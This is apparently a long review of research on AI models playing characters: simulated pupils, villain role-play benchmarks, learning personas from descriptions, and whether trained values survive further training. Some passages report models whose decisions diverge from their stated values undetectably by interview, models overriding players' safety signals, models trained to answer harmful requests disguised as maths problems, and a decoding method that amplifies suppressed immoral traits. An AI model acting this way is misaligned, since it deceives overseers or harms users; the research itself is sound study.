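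Xu and colleagues suggest that in conversation a model has to balance keeping the misconception against responding to the teacher. Earlier turns in which the pupil dropped the misconception may also have contributed. Once Raphael has subtracted correctly, the model is more likely to keep writing him as a boy who can subtract, just as one gracious remark by the foreman makes another more likely. This would fit the lower rates when the model wrote its own side of the conversation, though the study didn't test it directly.

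More capable models generally leaked less in this study, whereas in the May study they tended to be the least faithful. The prompts may explain the difference, because a strong model given a detailed profile has a wrong method to follow, while one given only a wrong answer has little to work from except its own solution. More reasoning didn't reliably help. Setting GPT-5.5 to high reasoning effort slightly reduced violations on single questions but increased them in conversations.

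### Training models on mistakes

Training on pupils' work might produce faithful simulated pupils where prompting doesn't. In *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues*, Scarlatos, Lee and colleagues (2026) had models write the pupil's next reply in dialogues from real online maths lessons. When the real pupil had made a mistake, GPT-4.1 with a simple prompt made the same mistake only 2.2% of the time. Adding either a personality profile based on the full conversation or a similar lesson to imitate raised this to about 3%. Llama 3.2 3B, a much smaller model, reached 8.2% after training on real pupils' replies.

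These rates are low partly because a particular child's next mistake is hard to predict, and even an experienced teacher might not be able to do it. Further training to raise the average of seven measures of realism also lowered the small model's rate from 8.2% to 5.8%, so a simulated pupil can become more realistic overall while making less realistic mistakes.

The content of the training examples also matters. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Misconception Acquisition Dynamics in Large Language Models*, trained three small models on algebra misconceptions, such as expanding b(cx + d) as bcx + d. They required a simulated pupil to reproduce the mistake at least 90% of the time where it applied and to solve at least 90% of other problems correctly. Models could learn a misconception from worked solutions. When the examples gave only wrong final answers, the models reproduced the mistakes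 less than 30% of the time, even after 1,600 examples.

Models that learned a single misconception also began to fail on problems where it didn't apply. Mixing correct solutions into the training data largely fixed this, sometimes with only one correct example for every four mistaken ones. When Liu and colleagues taught the models ten misconceptions at once, accuracy on ordinary problems rose from 93% to 98%. They suggest that seeing several kinds of error helped the models distinguish right from wrong reasoning. A model can therefore learn to make a pupil's mistakes without losing the correct method.

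Do and colleagues trained two small models on invented replies in which pupils corrected themselves after targeted feedback and otherwise defended their answer, kept it or became confused. On the two sets of problems, the selective flip score rose by 0.555 and 0.250 for Qwen3 4B, and by 0.447 and 0.090 for Llama 3.1 8B. The gains partly carried over to the problem set a model hadn't trained on. But the score covers only the reply to one piece of feedback, so it doesn't show whether the simulated pupil would apply the same faulty rule to a new problem.

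### StudentSim

In *StudentSim* (September 2026), Yang, Wang and colleagues went further and trained a separate simulator for each of 60 real learners: 30 chess players, 15 people learning English and 15 maths pupils. One person's records are too few to train a good simulator on their own, so the team trained each one in two stages. They first trained a small model, Qwen3 4B, on the records of 100 or 200 people in the same subject. They then trained a copy of it on one person's records, about 1,000 for a chess player and 153 for a maths pupil. Some examples contain only a problem and the learner's response, while others add a tutor's guidance and the corrected answer.

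The simulator is scored on fidelity and responsiveness. Fidelity is how closely it matches the learner's own responses. For chess moves and multiple-choice maths answers, this is the share it predicts exactly. For English essays, it is based on how closely the number and types of errors match. Responsiveness is how often the simulator corrects its wrong responses after guidance.

| Subject | Fidelity, GPT-5.4 | Fidelity, trained simulators | Responsiveness, GPT-5.4 | Responsiveness, trained simulators |
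|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 0.232 | 0.515 | 0.719 | 0.907 |
| English | 0.514 | 0.562 | 0.595 | 0.642 |
| Maths | 0.612 | 0.638 | 0.710 | 0.918 |

The chess result is the strongest evidence that training captured individual differences. In one position, three players chose three different moves, and each player's simulator predicted the right one. Learning from many people also helped. When Yang and colleagues replaced the first stage with one player's records repeated 100 times, average fidelity for three players fell from 0.513 to 0.460.

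The maths result is much weaker. The real pupils answered 70.6% of the test problems correctly, so a simulator that always chose the right answer would have a fidelity of about 0.71, higher than the trained simulators' 0.638. The score therefore doesn't show that the trained simulators reproduce pupils' mistakes well.

Responsiveness counts only whether the simulator reaches the correct answer after guidance that is always relevant, so it also doesn't measure whether the simulator reacts to teaching as the real learner would. A pupil who dropped her misconception after any correction, as in the May study, could get a perfect score. Yang and colleagues chose this measure to reward an automated tutor for guidance that leads to the right answer, but a trainee teacher needs a pupil who sometimes stays confused.

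Expert players found no seriously misleading errors in 90.5% of responses from a chess tutor trained with a simulator as the pupil, compared with 71.6% for a tutor trained with GPT-5.4 as the pupil. However, only the first tutor's training penalised inaccurate descriptions of the board, so the better result may not be due to a more realistic pupil.

### Inability, habit or poor instructions

A model might play a pupil badly because it can't reason with a faulty rule, because post-training has made it tend to give correct and helpful answers, or because the prompt gives too little detail about the pupil. The evidence suggests that each of these contributes in different tests.

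Ross and Andreas's results are the best sign of a limit on ability, because their models often chose the wrong option even though the prompt described the misconception and no teacher was pressing for a better answer. The limit isn't fixed, since the small models in the algebra study learned to apply faulty rules reliably. But training may have created that ability rather than brought out an existing one. The stronger models in the May study offer better evidence of existing ability, because they explained the misconception correctly without any training on it.

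Poor instructions probably explain some of the failures in the May study, but not Raphael's, because his profile spelled out his method and included phrases for him to use. More detail isn't always better, either. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (2026), a review of research on automated tutoring, reports that teachers still find simulated pupils unrealistically attentive and inconsistent, with unconvincing language and emotions.

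The remaining explanation is that models have a habit of being correct and helpful, which may also make it harder for them to play villains. This would explain why simulated pupils so often move towards the right answer when a teacher questions them. But helpfulness and correctness are different habits, and a model might change its answer to please the teacher or because it has solved the problem again. The May study supports the second explanation, since simulated pupils rarely just agreed with the teacher and usually gave reasons for the new answer.

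A clearer test would be to have the teacher wrongly reject a correct answer. The model would change its answer if it were only going along with the teacher, but keep it if it solved the problem again. To find out whether post-training is responsible, researchers could give Raphael's full profile to a base model and the chat model made from it, and compare how often each borrows.

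## Playing selfish and cruel characters

Post-training teaches a model to be honest and considerate as well as correct. Villains lie, bully and take advantage of people, so if the Assistant's habits carry over into other characters, they should make its portrayals of villains the least accurate.

Suppose a model has to play a manipulative aunt who wants her nephew to sign his late father's house over to her. A good line might be: "Don't sign tonight, love, you're worn out. I'll just tell your gran you weren't ready to help." A model can fail in three ways. It can refuse, either by declining to write the scene or by interrupting it to say that manipulating people is wrong. It can soften her by having her admit she needs the money and promise to respect his decision. Or it can try to make her manipulative but be unable to, perhaps having her scream that he'll be sorry if he doesn't sign.

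A refusal to play a cruel character is easy to spot, but when a model plays one badly, the text may not show whether it is softening the character or can't write it. If an aunt who should apply subtle pressure screams instead, the model may be unable to write subtle pressure, or it may be able to but have learned to avoid deceit more than anger.

### Fidelity at four moral levels

Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Too Good to be Bad*, built a benchmark called Moral RolePlay to compare how well models play good and bad characters. They took scenes from a collection based on novels and had Gemini 2.5 Pro place each character at one of four levels:

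- Moral paragons are virtuous and selfless, like Jean Valjean in *Les Misérables*.
- Flawed but good characters mean well but have faults or use questionable methods.
- Egoists put their own interests first and manipulate others, without necessarily wishing them harm.
- Villains, such as the boy king Joffrey Baratheon, set out to hurt people or cause chaos.

The test set has 800 characters, 200 at each level, from 325 scenes. The prompt described the model as an expert actor, required it to write everything in the character's persona and tone, and then gave the character's profile and the scene. Presenting the task as acting was meant to make refusals less likely, so that low scores would reflect the quality of the performance.

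A model judge then looked for places where the character's words, actions or thoughts didn't fit the profile, and rated each from 1 (minor) to 5 (severe). The score for a character is:

S = 5 − 0.5D − 0.1Dₘ + 0.15T

D is the sum of the judge's ratings, Dₘ is the highest single rating, and T is the number of turns in which the character speaks. For example, if a character speaks five times and the judge finds one inconsistency rated 3 and another rated 1, then D = 4, Dₘ = 3 and T = 5. The score is 5 − 2 − 0.3 + 0.75 = 3.45. The score includes a bonus for extra turns because a longer dialogue has more room for mistakes.

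Average scores fell from 3.21 for paragons to 3.14 for flawed but good characters, 2.71 for egoists and 2.62 for villains. The total drop of 0.59 is about what an otherwise flawless portrayal would lose for one minor inconsistency. Almost three-quarters of the drop came between flawed but good characters and egoists, so models had trouble playing selfish characters, not only malicious ones. Changing the prompt from "You are playing the role of" to "You are the character of" made almost no difference.

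According to Yi and colleagues, models often replaced manipulation with open aggression. In one scene, the fairy queen Maeve is trying to get into the tower of Erawan, a paranoid king, and both are schemers. GLM-4.6 had them trade hints and provocations, and the judge deducted 8 points in total. Claude Opus 4.1, in its reasoning mode, wrote a shouting match in which Maeve called Erawan a fool and he shoved and threatened her, and the judge deducted 16 points.

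The table shows the seven models that they tested both with and without reasoning.

| Model | Paragons | Villains | Drop | Villains, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 3.23 | 2.48 | 0.75 | 2.53 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 3.15 | 2.43 | 0.72 | 2.50 |
| Qwen3 Max | 3.19 | 2.48 | 0.71 | 2.33 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.20 | 2.56 | 0.64 | 2.54 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 3.32 | 2.71 | 0.61 | 2.82 |
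| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.39 | 2.80 | 0.59 | 2.75 |
| GLM-4.5 | 3.15 | 2.69 | 0.46 | 2.55 |

Reasoning raised the villain scores of three models and lowered those of the other four, and the average barely changed (2.59 without reasoning, 2.57 with it).

Models' positions on Arena, a ranking of chatbots by users' votes, also didn't predict how well they played villains. GLM-4.6 played villains best, scoring 2.96, but was tenth on Arena. Claude Opus 4.1 with reasoning shared first place on Arena but came 14th of 18 for villains. Across the 18 entries, the correlation between the two scores is about 0.04. The results therefore don't show that better assistants play villains worse, which would produce a negative correlation.

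### Is safety training to blame?

Yi and colleagues attribute the drop to safety training, the part of post-training that teaches a model to avoid harmful replies. They point out that three of the villains' most heavily penalised traits, hypocritical (average penalty 3.55), deceitful (3.54) and selfish (3.52), are the opposite of what developers want from an assistant.

The full list of traits fits this explanation less well. The 23 villains described as loyal had an average penalty of 3.74, higher than any of those three. Even loyal paragons had a higher penalty (3.43) than cruel villains (3.33). There is no obvious reason why safety training would suppress loyalty. Some traits may be hard to get across in a short scene.

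They also argue that models known for strong safety training are affected most, and cite the low ranking of Anthropic's Claude models. Claude Opus 4.1 has the largest drop in the table, but Grok 4 Fast and Qwen3 Max are close behind, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 is in the middle. The models also differ in size, training text and much else, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of safety training.

Other differences between good and bad characters could contribute to the drop. Villains made up only 2.6% of the characters in the full collection, so models may have read less of their dialogue. But rarity can't explain the drop for egoists, who were more common than paragons. If villains tended to speak less, some of the difference between paragons and villains could also come from the length bonus, which the published averages combine with the deductions. Four extra turns are worth 0.60, slightly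 more than that whole difference.

The judge's scoring may also be flawed. It checks for conflicts with a list of traits, so a villain who sneers in every line might lose few points even if his scheme would fool nobody. The models were never asked to explain how Maeve would deceive Erawan, so the study has only half of a paired test.

A harmless deception would be a useful control. For example, the aunt could be steering her nephew away from the house because his friends are inside preparing a surprise party. If the model has her deceive him deftly in that scene, and scream at him only when she wants the house for herself, it can write skilful deception.

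### Separating bad character from fame

Jun, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying and Mitigating Bottlenecks in Role-Playing Agents*, addressed some of these problems. They wrote profiles of 109 famous characters and 102 invented ones, using the same 28 fields for each, such as goals, dislikes and education. GPT-4o classified 106 of the characters as moral and 105 as immoral. The two groups' profiles were similar in length, averaging 609 and 570 words. Each profile also had a version in continuous prose.

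Five open models played the characters in two tests. One was an interview, scored from 1 to 5. In the other, three characters talked for 18 turns, and GPT-4o rated how human they seemed, how faithful they were to their profiles and how good the story was.

Immoral characters scored 0.20 to 0.35 lower than moral ones in the interviews. Scenes with two or three immoral characters scored 5.9 to 9.2 points lower than scenes with none or one, which averaged between 24.9 and 44.8. A character's fame made little difference, as did whether the profile was a form or prose. Famous and invented characters' interview scores differed by at most 0.07. Invented characters did slightly better in the scenes, but the difference was statistically significant for only one model.

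The scenes are better evidence than the interviews, because one of the five interview ratings is for controlling toxicity, and a model that plays a villain faithfully could score lower on it. Three human readers also gave the moral characters higher scores in both tests. Each reader scored a different share of the output from two models.

Jun and colleagues then had a model rewrite the profiles to reverse each character's morality. Making moral characters immoral lowered DeepSeek V3.2's scene score by 19.9 points, while making immoral characters moral raised it by only 1.8. If only morality had changed, both shifts should have been near 9.2 points, the model's original gap between moral and immoral characters. Characters rewritten to be immoral scored 24.9, far below the 35.6 for those who were immoral originally, so the rewriting probably also made the characters cruder or less coherent.

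Changing only the character's motivations in the profile had a smaller effect in the same direction. DeepSeek's score fell by 15.5 points when the motivations became immoral and rose by 1.8 when they became moral. Both changes made the character equally contradictory, by giving a kind man a cruel goal or a cruel man a kind one. The contradiction might explain some of the fall, but it didn't lower the score in the second case.

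Scores fell steeply as more of the characters in a scene had profiles with immoral goals or principles, but unpleasant personality traits lowered them much less. The models' greater difficulty with immoral goals fits the trouble Claude had with Maeve.

### The same model before and after preference training

The strongest evidence about training comes from OLMo 3.1 32B, an open model available at several stages of post-training. Jun and colleagues tested three versions. The first had been trained on example dialogues. The second had also gone through preference training, which adjusts the model towards the reply in each pair that people or a model preferred. The third had received further training on tasks whose answers software can check.

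The table gives the scene ratings for fidelity to the profile, and the average of all three ratings.

| Version of OLMo | Fidelity, moral | Fidelity, immoral | Average, moral | Average, immoral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example dialogues | 15.88 | 13.44 | 19.70 | 15.37 |
| After preference training | 16.67 | 7.01 | 25.42 | 17.79 |
| After training on checkable tasks | 15.24 | 7.58 | 26.81 | 20.28 |

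Preference training almost halved OLMo's fidelity to immoral characters and left its fidelity to moral ones about the same. Before this training, the difference in fidelity between the two groups was too small to be statistically significant. The model, characters and judge were otherwise the same, so this is much better evidence of the training's effect than a comparison of Claude with GLM. The average score for immoral characters still rose, mainly because the stories improved.

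The result covers one family of models and doesn't identify what in the preference training made the portrayals worse. People may prefer replies that are harmless, warm, clear or helpful, and any of these preferences could weaken the portrayal of a villain. The result also can't show that post-training caused the whole drop. Immoral characters already averaged 4.3 points lower before preference training, and Jun and colleagues acknowledge that conflict and manipulation may be harder to write in any case.

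### Recovering what the model leaves out

If training suppresses a villain's worst qualities, it might be possible to bring them back without any more training. Jun and colleagues tried this with a method called field-aware contrastive decoding. A language model gives every possible next word or word fragment a score, and higher-scoring ones are more likely to appear in the text. The method calculates these scores twice, once with the full profile and once with a cleaned profile that leaves out the immoral fields. It then exaggerates the difference:

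new score = full-profile score + α × (full-profile score − cleaned-profile score)

The researchers set α to 1. Suppose a villain is about to say what he will do to a rival. With the full profile, "forgive" scores 2.0 and "ruin" scores 1.5, so the model is more likely to choose "forgive". With the cleaned profile, "forgive" still scores 2.0 but "ruin" scores only 0.5. The new score is 2.0 + (2.0 − 2.0) = 2.0 for "forgive" and 1.5 + (1.5 − 0.5) = 2.5 for "ruin", so the model is now more likely to choose "ruin".

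A small classifier selects which fields to remove. For Sherlock Holmes's enemy Moriarty, it removed his goal of building a criminal empire but kept his unusual control over his emotions, since self-control isn't immoral in itself.

With this method, fidelity for immoral characters rose from 6.4 to 14.4 in Qwen3 8B and from 15.8 to 24.4 in Mistral Small. Their average across the three ratings rose less, from 18.9 to 22.6 in Qwen and from 29.2 to 32.1 in Mistral. The gap between moral and immoral characters shrank by a quarter in Qwen (from 6.0 to 4.5 points) and by more than 60% in Mistral (from 5.9 to 2.2). Moral characters' scores rose slightly in Qwen and fell slightly in Mistral.

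The choice of fields mattered. When the researchers removed random fields from Qwen's comparison profile instead, immoral characters averaged only 19.2. Just telling the model to stay in character gave immoral characters an average of 19.7 and made it play moral characters worse.

These results are good reason to think the models were softening their villains. The method gives the model no new information or practice, so the model must already have been able to write more faithful villains than it did by default. Lu and colleagues' experiment also supports this conclusion, since pushing models away from the Assistant made them take on their roles more fully. A weak villain is therefore poor evidence that a model couldn't produce a stronger one, which matters for safety tests.

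The results also make it less likely that GPT-4o, the judge, was rewarding characters for being nice, since making them nastier should then have lowered their scores. But the method could raise fidelity scores by making a character announce what is in his profile. A Moriarty who keeps mentioning his criminal empire matches his description without being a convincing mastermind. Human readers did see a clear improvement in Qwen's immoral characters, from 2.69 to 3.25 out of 5, but hardly any in Mistral's (3.39 to 3.47).

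The models could play villains more faithfully without producing much dangerous content. The share of immoral characters' lines flagged by a safety classifier rose from 0.30% to 0.69% in Qwen and from 0.22% to 0.50% in Mistral. Most of what the models had been leaving out was evidently not harmful by that classifier's standards.

### Choosing against the character

A model can also soften a character by making a kinder choice than the character would. *RoleCDE* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested this with nearly 24,000 dilemmas that set a role's values against ordinary morality. For each dilemma, the model picks one of two options and explains why. In one, a trade compliance officer has to decide whether to report a minor problem that could delay an urgent shipment.

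A language model acting as judge sorted the answers into four types, based on which option the tested model chose and whether it had weighed the other side. This helps distinguish softening a character from being unable to play it, because a model that sets out the character's reasons and then chooses against them has at least identified what the character wants.

Twelve of the 17 models chose the role's values less than half the time. GPT-4.1 chose them in 58.5% of dilemmas, GPT-5.1 in about a quarter and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 12.6%. Haiku weighed both sides before taking the moral option in 68.6% of dilemmas, and took it without weighing the role's values in 18.7%. DeepSeek V3.2 took the moral option without weighing the role's values in 48.4% of dilemmas, so its answers are weaker evidence of whether it understood the role. Making the dilemmas harder changed these patterns very little.

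However, many of the moral choices may have been in character. The roles are mostly ordinary people, and GPT-4o wrote their values to conflict with the ethical option. A compliance officer who reports a compliance problem is doing the job, but the benchmark counts this as abandoning the role. The results show that many models lean towards the moral option, but are weaker evidence that the models play their characters badly.

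Lai and colleagues also trained two small models, from the Llama and Qwen families, on answers that favoured the role. The models' choices then moved towards the role's values, and the models didn't lose general ability. Choosing between two options is much easier than writing a manipulative conversation, so this doesn't show that training would fix the Maeve scene.

### Breaking character and refusing to stop

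The actor prompt in Moral RolePlay discouraged refusals, and the scenes had no user who might be upset by a villain. In a game, the villain is talking to a real person, and the model should sometimes tone the villain down.

*RoleFUZZER* (Ghate, Saxon and colleagues, 2026) tested five roles, including a game antagonist. The instructions required the antagonist to stay menacing and in role, but also to keep the intensity right for the genre and respect safety signals, which players use to show that a scene has gone too far. Another model played the users, and software kept varying their behaviour to find situations in which the antagonist broke one of these rules. Three models each went through 240 eight-turn conversations.

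Claude Haiku 4.5 failed by breaking character, while the open models Qwen3 32B and Gemma 4 31B stayed in character but overrode the player's safety signals. Because the software was searching for failures, the results show what kinds of mistakes each model makes, not how often players would encounter them.

Haiku's failure is closest to refusal, since it stopped playing the villain when it should have continued. The open models had the reverse problem of continuing when they should have stopped. A score based only on fidelity to the character would favour them, even though carrying on is worse for a player who has asked the villain to stop.

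## Training a model on descriptions alone

In most of the experiments so far, the prompt described the character, so the model could use the description while generating its response. A developer can instead put the description in the training text and leave it out of the prompt. The model then has to produce the behaviour from what it learned about the character in training, without having been trained on examples of it. If models can do this, developers could shape the Assistant by training it on descriptions of itself, and other people's writing about AI in the training data could also change its behaviour by accident.

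### The Pangolin experiment

Berglund, Stickland and colleagues introduced this kind of test in *Taken out of context* (2023). They were concerned that a model might read about a safety test during training and later pass it at the first attempt. This would require what they called "out-of-context reasoning", the ability to use facts from training that are not in the prompt and that the prompt refers to only indirectly.

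They invented seven chatbots, each with one habit, and tested models in three steps:

1. They trained a base model on statements about the chatbots, such as that Pangolin answers in German.
2. They checked that none of these statements contained an example of the behaviour, so the model never saw Pangolin reply to anyone.
3. They asked the model in English how Pangolin would answer a question, for instance about the weather. The prompt didn't mention German, and the model had to reply without reasoning in writing first.

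Berglund and colleagues' first attempt failed. They trained the largest GPT-3 model on 300 copies of one sentence about each chatbot, and at most 6% of its replies fitted the descriptions. The model scored 2% without this training, and they attributed the difference to noise in the scoring.

The researchers then had ChatGPT reword each description in 300 ways, such as "Want German? Talk to Pangolin", and accuracy rose to 17%. They didn't establish why rewording helps, but they noticed a related failure. A model trained on a sentence saying that a certain man was mayor of a town couldn't name him when asked who the mayor was. A model that has seen a fact in only one form may be able to use it only in that form.

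Accuracy rose further, to 37% with one of the prompts, when the training text also described three other chatbots and showed them doing their tasks. These examples may have taught the model that a chatbot's description predicts its behaviour. The examples had no effect without the rewordings.

The table shows how often the largest and smallest GPT-3 models behaved as each chatbot should, after training with both the rewordings and the extra examples.

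| Chatbot | Described behaviour | Largest model | Smallest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quokka | Always says "I am helpful, harmless, and honest" | 100% | 60% |
| Raccoon | Gives the opposite of an adjective | 70% | 0% |
| Aardvark | Gives a country's calling code | 60% | 0% |
| Narwhal | Says whether a text is positive or negative | 10% | 10% |
| Kakapo | Picks out the name in a text | 10% | 0% |
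| Pangolin | Answers in German | 0% | 0% |
| Albatross | Answers incorrectly | 0% | 0% |

Pangolin, the example later papers usually cite, was one of the failures in this test. Results for Pangolin were better in a harder version, in which the prompt mentioned only the company that made the chatbot, so the model had to combine two facts from separate documents, that Latent AI makes Pangolin and that Pangolin answers in German. The best model averaged only 9% across the seven chatbots, but with one wording of the prompt, GPT-3 models replied in German to most questions. Pangolin's score of zero in the table may therefore reflect the prompt more than what the model had learned.

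Accuracy rose steadily with size, from 10% for the smallest of the four GPT-3 models to 37% for the largest. Berglund and colleagues also tested whether models could state what each chatbot does when the question was worded in a way they hadn't seen in training. Even the smallest models learned to do this almost perfectly, but they improved much less at acting on the descriptions. The same gap between describing and enacting appears when the description is in the prompt. Part of it comes from the tasks, since small models also did worse when given explicit instructions in the prompt.

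### Descriptions as a head start

A description that doesn't change behaviour straight away can still affect what a model learns later. Berglund and colleagues gave one copy of a small model, LLaMA 7B, the descriptions of all the chatbots and left Pangolin out of the other copy's training text. They then used reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat replies that earn a high reward. The model had to write film reviews, and the reward was:

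reward = how positive the review is (from 0 to 1) + 10 if it is in German

The prompt was in English and didn't mention German. The copy trained on descriptions of Pangolin learned to get the bonus, and after 500 training steps it wrote 88% of its reviews in German. The other copy never did, and only learned to write more positive reviews. Reinforcement learning can strengthen a behaviour only if the model sometimes produces it, and the descriptions probably made German replies just common enough to be rewarded.

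The rewarded model then also tended to answer in German when playing other chatbots. The description had helped it discover the behaviour, but after further training the behaviour was no longer specific to that character.

Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025), in *Out-of-Context Abduction*, found a similar head start in GPT-4o, a much larger model. They trained GPT-4o on descriptions of three chatbots, including Axolotl, which uses words that begin with vowels, and then on answers with no name attached, in seven rounds. In the first round, 30 to 40% of the words in each answer began with a vowel, and the share rose each round until it exceeded 90%.

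After four rounds, about half the words in GPT-4o's own answers began with a vowel. A copy that hadn't been trained on the descriptions took all seven rounds to reach that level. GPT-4o also gave its name as Axolotl more often in the early rounds, which suggests that it connected the answers with the descriptions. But it used the name less often from the third round onwards, even as the behaviour grew stronger, and by the sixth round the name was rarer than before the training on answers began.

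The evidence is limited to one behaviour in one model, and the smaller GPT-4o mini showed no benefit. The comparison is also weaker than the one in the Pangolin experiment, because the second copy of GPT-4o had no training on descriptions. Some of the head start could therefore come from the extra training rather than from the descriptions of Axolotl. Comparing against a copy trained only on descriptions of the other two chatbots would have ruled this out.

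In another test, Imran and colleagues showed GPT-4o a conversation with replies in German and asked the model its name. It answered "Pangolin" at least 84% of the time, compared with 49% when it saw no conversation. It couldn't identify Axolotl or Albatross from their replies.

### A possible mechanism

One explanation for out-of-context reasoning is that training strengthens a concept the model already has. Wang, Engels and colleagues looked for this in Gemma 3 12B in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025). In one task, they trained the model to choose the safe option in many situations without telling it which option was safe. In another, they trained it on the inputs and outputs of a mathematical function with a meaningless name. The model could later describe things that were never stated in its training data, such as what the function does.

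The researchers trained a small set of added weights in one layer of the network and examined what these weights added to the model's internal activity. The addition nearly always lay along the same line, in either direction, even for words from an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. The training had in effect produced a steering pattern like those in the risk-taking experiments. When the researchers trained such a pattern directly, with no other changes to the model, it worked about as well as the added weights on the main tasks.

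For the model trained to be safe, the ten words most closely associated with the pattern included "cautious" and words for "reduce" in several languages, but also "clarinet". Wang and colleagues suggest that the model already represents caution and uses that representation for many purposes, so strengthening it would change both the model's choices and its answers about itself.

These tasks trained the model on examples, the reverse of the Pangolin experiment, so they don't show what happens when a model learns from descriptions. If the mechanism is similar, it would help explain which descriptions work. A model that can already give opposites would only need to link that ability to the name Raccoon. A description of a complicated or unfamiliar procedure would help much less, because the model has no existing concept to strengthen.

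### Writing the Assistant into pre-training

Some developers now use training documents to shape the Assistant. A typical document might be an invented article or memo about an AI system that follows certain principles. The developers hope that post-training will then bring out a character whose values the model has already learned, and that these values will also guide it in situations where nobody has shown it what to do.

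In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) tried a more ambitious version, starting at the beginning of pre-training. They wrote a constitution of 35 principles for the Assistant and had a language model add comments based on it to about 10% of the documents. The comments averaged 53 tokens (words or word fragments) and were written in the first person about the preceding text, so they were closer to examples of the Assistant's voice than to descriptions of it.

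The researchers trained models with 3 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens. They included the comments throughout pre-training for some models, only at the end for others, and not at all for the rest. They then gave all the models the same post-training on 300,000 conversations, in which the Assistant spoke in the same voice as the comments.

In one test, each question offered four possible actions, only one of which followed the constitution. The model that had seen the comments from the start chose that action 66.7% of the time, compared with 55.2% for the model that had never seen them. Before post-training, their scores were 52.1% and 49.3%, a difference that could be due to chance. In a set of moral dilemmas, the difference in how often the two models chose a risky action grew from 2.8 percentage points before post-training to 18.2 after.

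The comments therefore had little visible effect until post-training connected them to the Assistant, a connection Minder and colleagues call "persona binding". Post-training on ordinary replies did not bring out the advantage on the dilemmas. Models that saw the comments only at the end of pre-training showed no improvement on the dilemmas, although they resisted attempts to trick them into giving harmful answers at least as well as models that saw the comments from the start.

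To check whether some of the values came from pre-training, Minder and colleagues removed every post-training conversation that cited a particular principle. The model that had seen the comments still cited the missing principles, at 21% of the usual rate on average, while the model without comments never did. This is weaker evidence about behaviour, because citing a principle is closer to describing a value than to acting on it.

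The researchers also tried third-person comments and plain summaries of the documents. On the constitution test, both did little better than no comments. This is some evidence that a model learns a character better from the character's own words, but the comparison used smaller models. At that size, even the standard first-person comments raised the score only from 26% to 37%, and guessing would score 25%.

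The constitution test and the dilemmas both compared the probabilities the models gave to listed options, because models this small often hedge or refuse when they write freely. These tests measured which action a model favours, not whether it can write convincingly as the character.

After further training on 60,000 examples from a chemistry dataset, every model did worse on the constitution test and the dilemmas, but those that had seen the comments from the start kept their lead. Resistance to harmful requests fell sharply in all the models. On one set of direct requests, the share that got harmful answers rose from about 2% to between 20% and 60%. Mixing 3,000 of the earlier safety examples into the chemistry training restored both the scores and the resistance to harmful requests. Minder and colleagues did not test whether the values survive reinforcement learning, which now makes up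 a large part of post-training.

### Descriptions against examples

In *Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) compared descriptions and examples directly. They invented a world in which AI clerks assign crews to trading voyages. A clerk can either follow a charter, which sets out who qualifies for a voyage and who has priority, or choose the cheapest crew.

GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion parameters, was trained on 190 million tokens of documents about clerks who follow the charter. It then received some general training as an assistant, followed by 8,192 examples of assignments in which the charter and the lowest price pointed to the same crew. The model could learn how to do the task from these examples, but not which motive was right.

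When the two motives later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. A model trained on unrelated documents did so 37% of the time, and one trained on documents about profit-seeking clerks only 5%. The documents therefore largely determined how the model generalised from examples that fitted both motives.

The effect was easy to undo. In another run, Baines and colleagues replaced 2% of the examples (164 of 8,192) with cases in which the clerk broke the charter to save money. The model then followed the charter 13% of the time, compared with 5% for a model that had read unrelated documents. Training on a billion tokens of charter documents raised the figure only to 17%.

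The model now usually chose the cheapest crew, but its answers about the charter's rules were about as accurate as before, and it was about as likely to state a preference for following rules over making a profit. A developer who only interviewed it would have had no reason to suspect a problem. The examples influenced its decisions more than its knowledge of the rules did.

About half of the original documents contained worked examples. One memo, for instance, listed the records of four crews that were tied on the first two criteria and explained why the crew passed over most often that quarter should get the voyage. When Baines and colleagues replaced such documents with general discussion of the rules, a smaller model, Gemma 3 12B, followed the charter 37% of the time, compared with 65% with the worked examples and 22% with unrelated documents. Relative to the unrelated documents, descriptions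 alone had about a third of the effect of the original mixture. Some of the general memos still included a brief illustration with named crews, so pure description might have even less effect.

A harder test involved two of the charter's seven rules for choosing a crew, which appeared in the documents but never decided an assignment in the later examples. Even when all the later examples clearly favoured the charter, GLM-4.5-Air applied these two rules only 53% of the time, up from 19% without the charter documents. Gemma 3 27B's rate rose only from 26% to 37%. Removing the worked examples of these rules from the documents reduced the gains in both models.

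Results were more discouraging for "Python 4", an invented programming language. Baines and colleagues trained models on documents describing all its rules, then on coding solutions that used only some of them, such as ending every line with two semicolons. During the second stage, the models became less likely to follow the rules that the solutions left out. The solutions may have taught them to write code without those rules. If so, examples can weaken a described behaviour just by omitting it.

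Giving a model the full charter in the prompt made it follow the charter more often, but mentioning the charter by name made little difference. The model was evidently worse at applying rules it had learned in training than rules given in the prompt.

Most of these results come from a single training run in a simple fictional world, and AI companies may have better methods. Baines and colleagues also cite conflicting results from the companies. Researchers at Anthropic found that the benefits of training on documents about a constitution could last through reinforcement learning, while researchers at OpenAI found that similar benefits tended to disappear when they trained a model to reason.

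### Rewarding the model for breaking its rules

In the charter experiment, the model saw a few examples that contradicted its documents. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) tested stronger pressure by directly rewarding a model for breaking its rules. They gave OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b a constitution with five rules: avoid harm, be honest, never cheat on an evaluation, favour America, and prefer certain cheeses. They included the last two because the original model had no such preferences, so any change would be easy to see.

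The model learned its constitution from documents, example answers and rewards for following it, so the study doesn't test description alone. It does show how well a character lasts when a model has learned it in several ways. After this training, the model almost always chose the listed cheeses and American companies, and it could give the reasons in its constitution.

The researchers then rewarded the model for answering harmful requests rewritten as maths problems. After 60 steps, the original gpt-oss-20b gave harmful answers to 82% of new requests in this form, up from 8%, compared with 60% for the models trained on the constitution. By 120 steps, the rates were about the same. Continuing to reward the constitution on other prompts slowed the rise, but the rate still reached 65%. The delay was about as long for a model trained on a constitution without the rule against harm, so that rule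 in particular can't have caused it.

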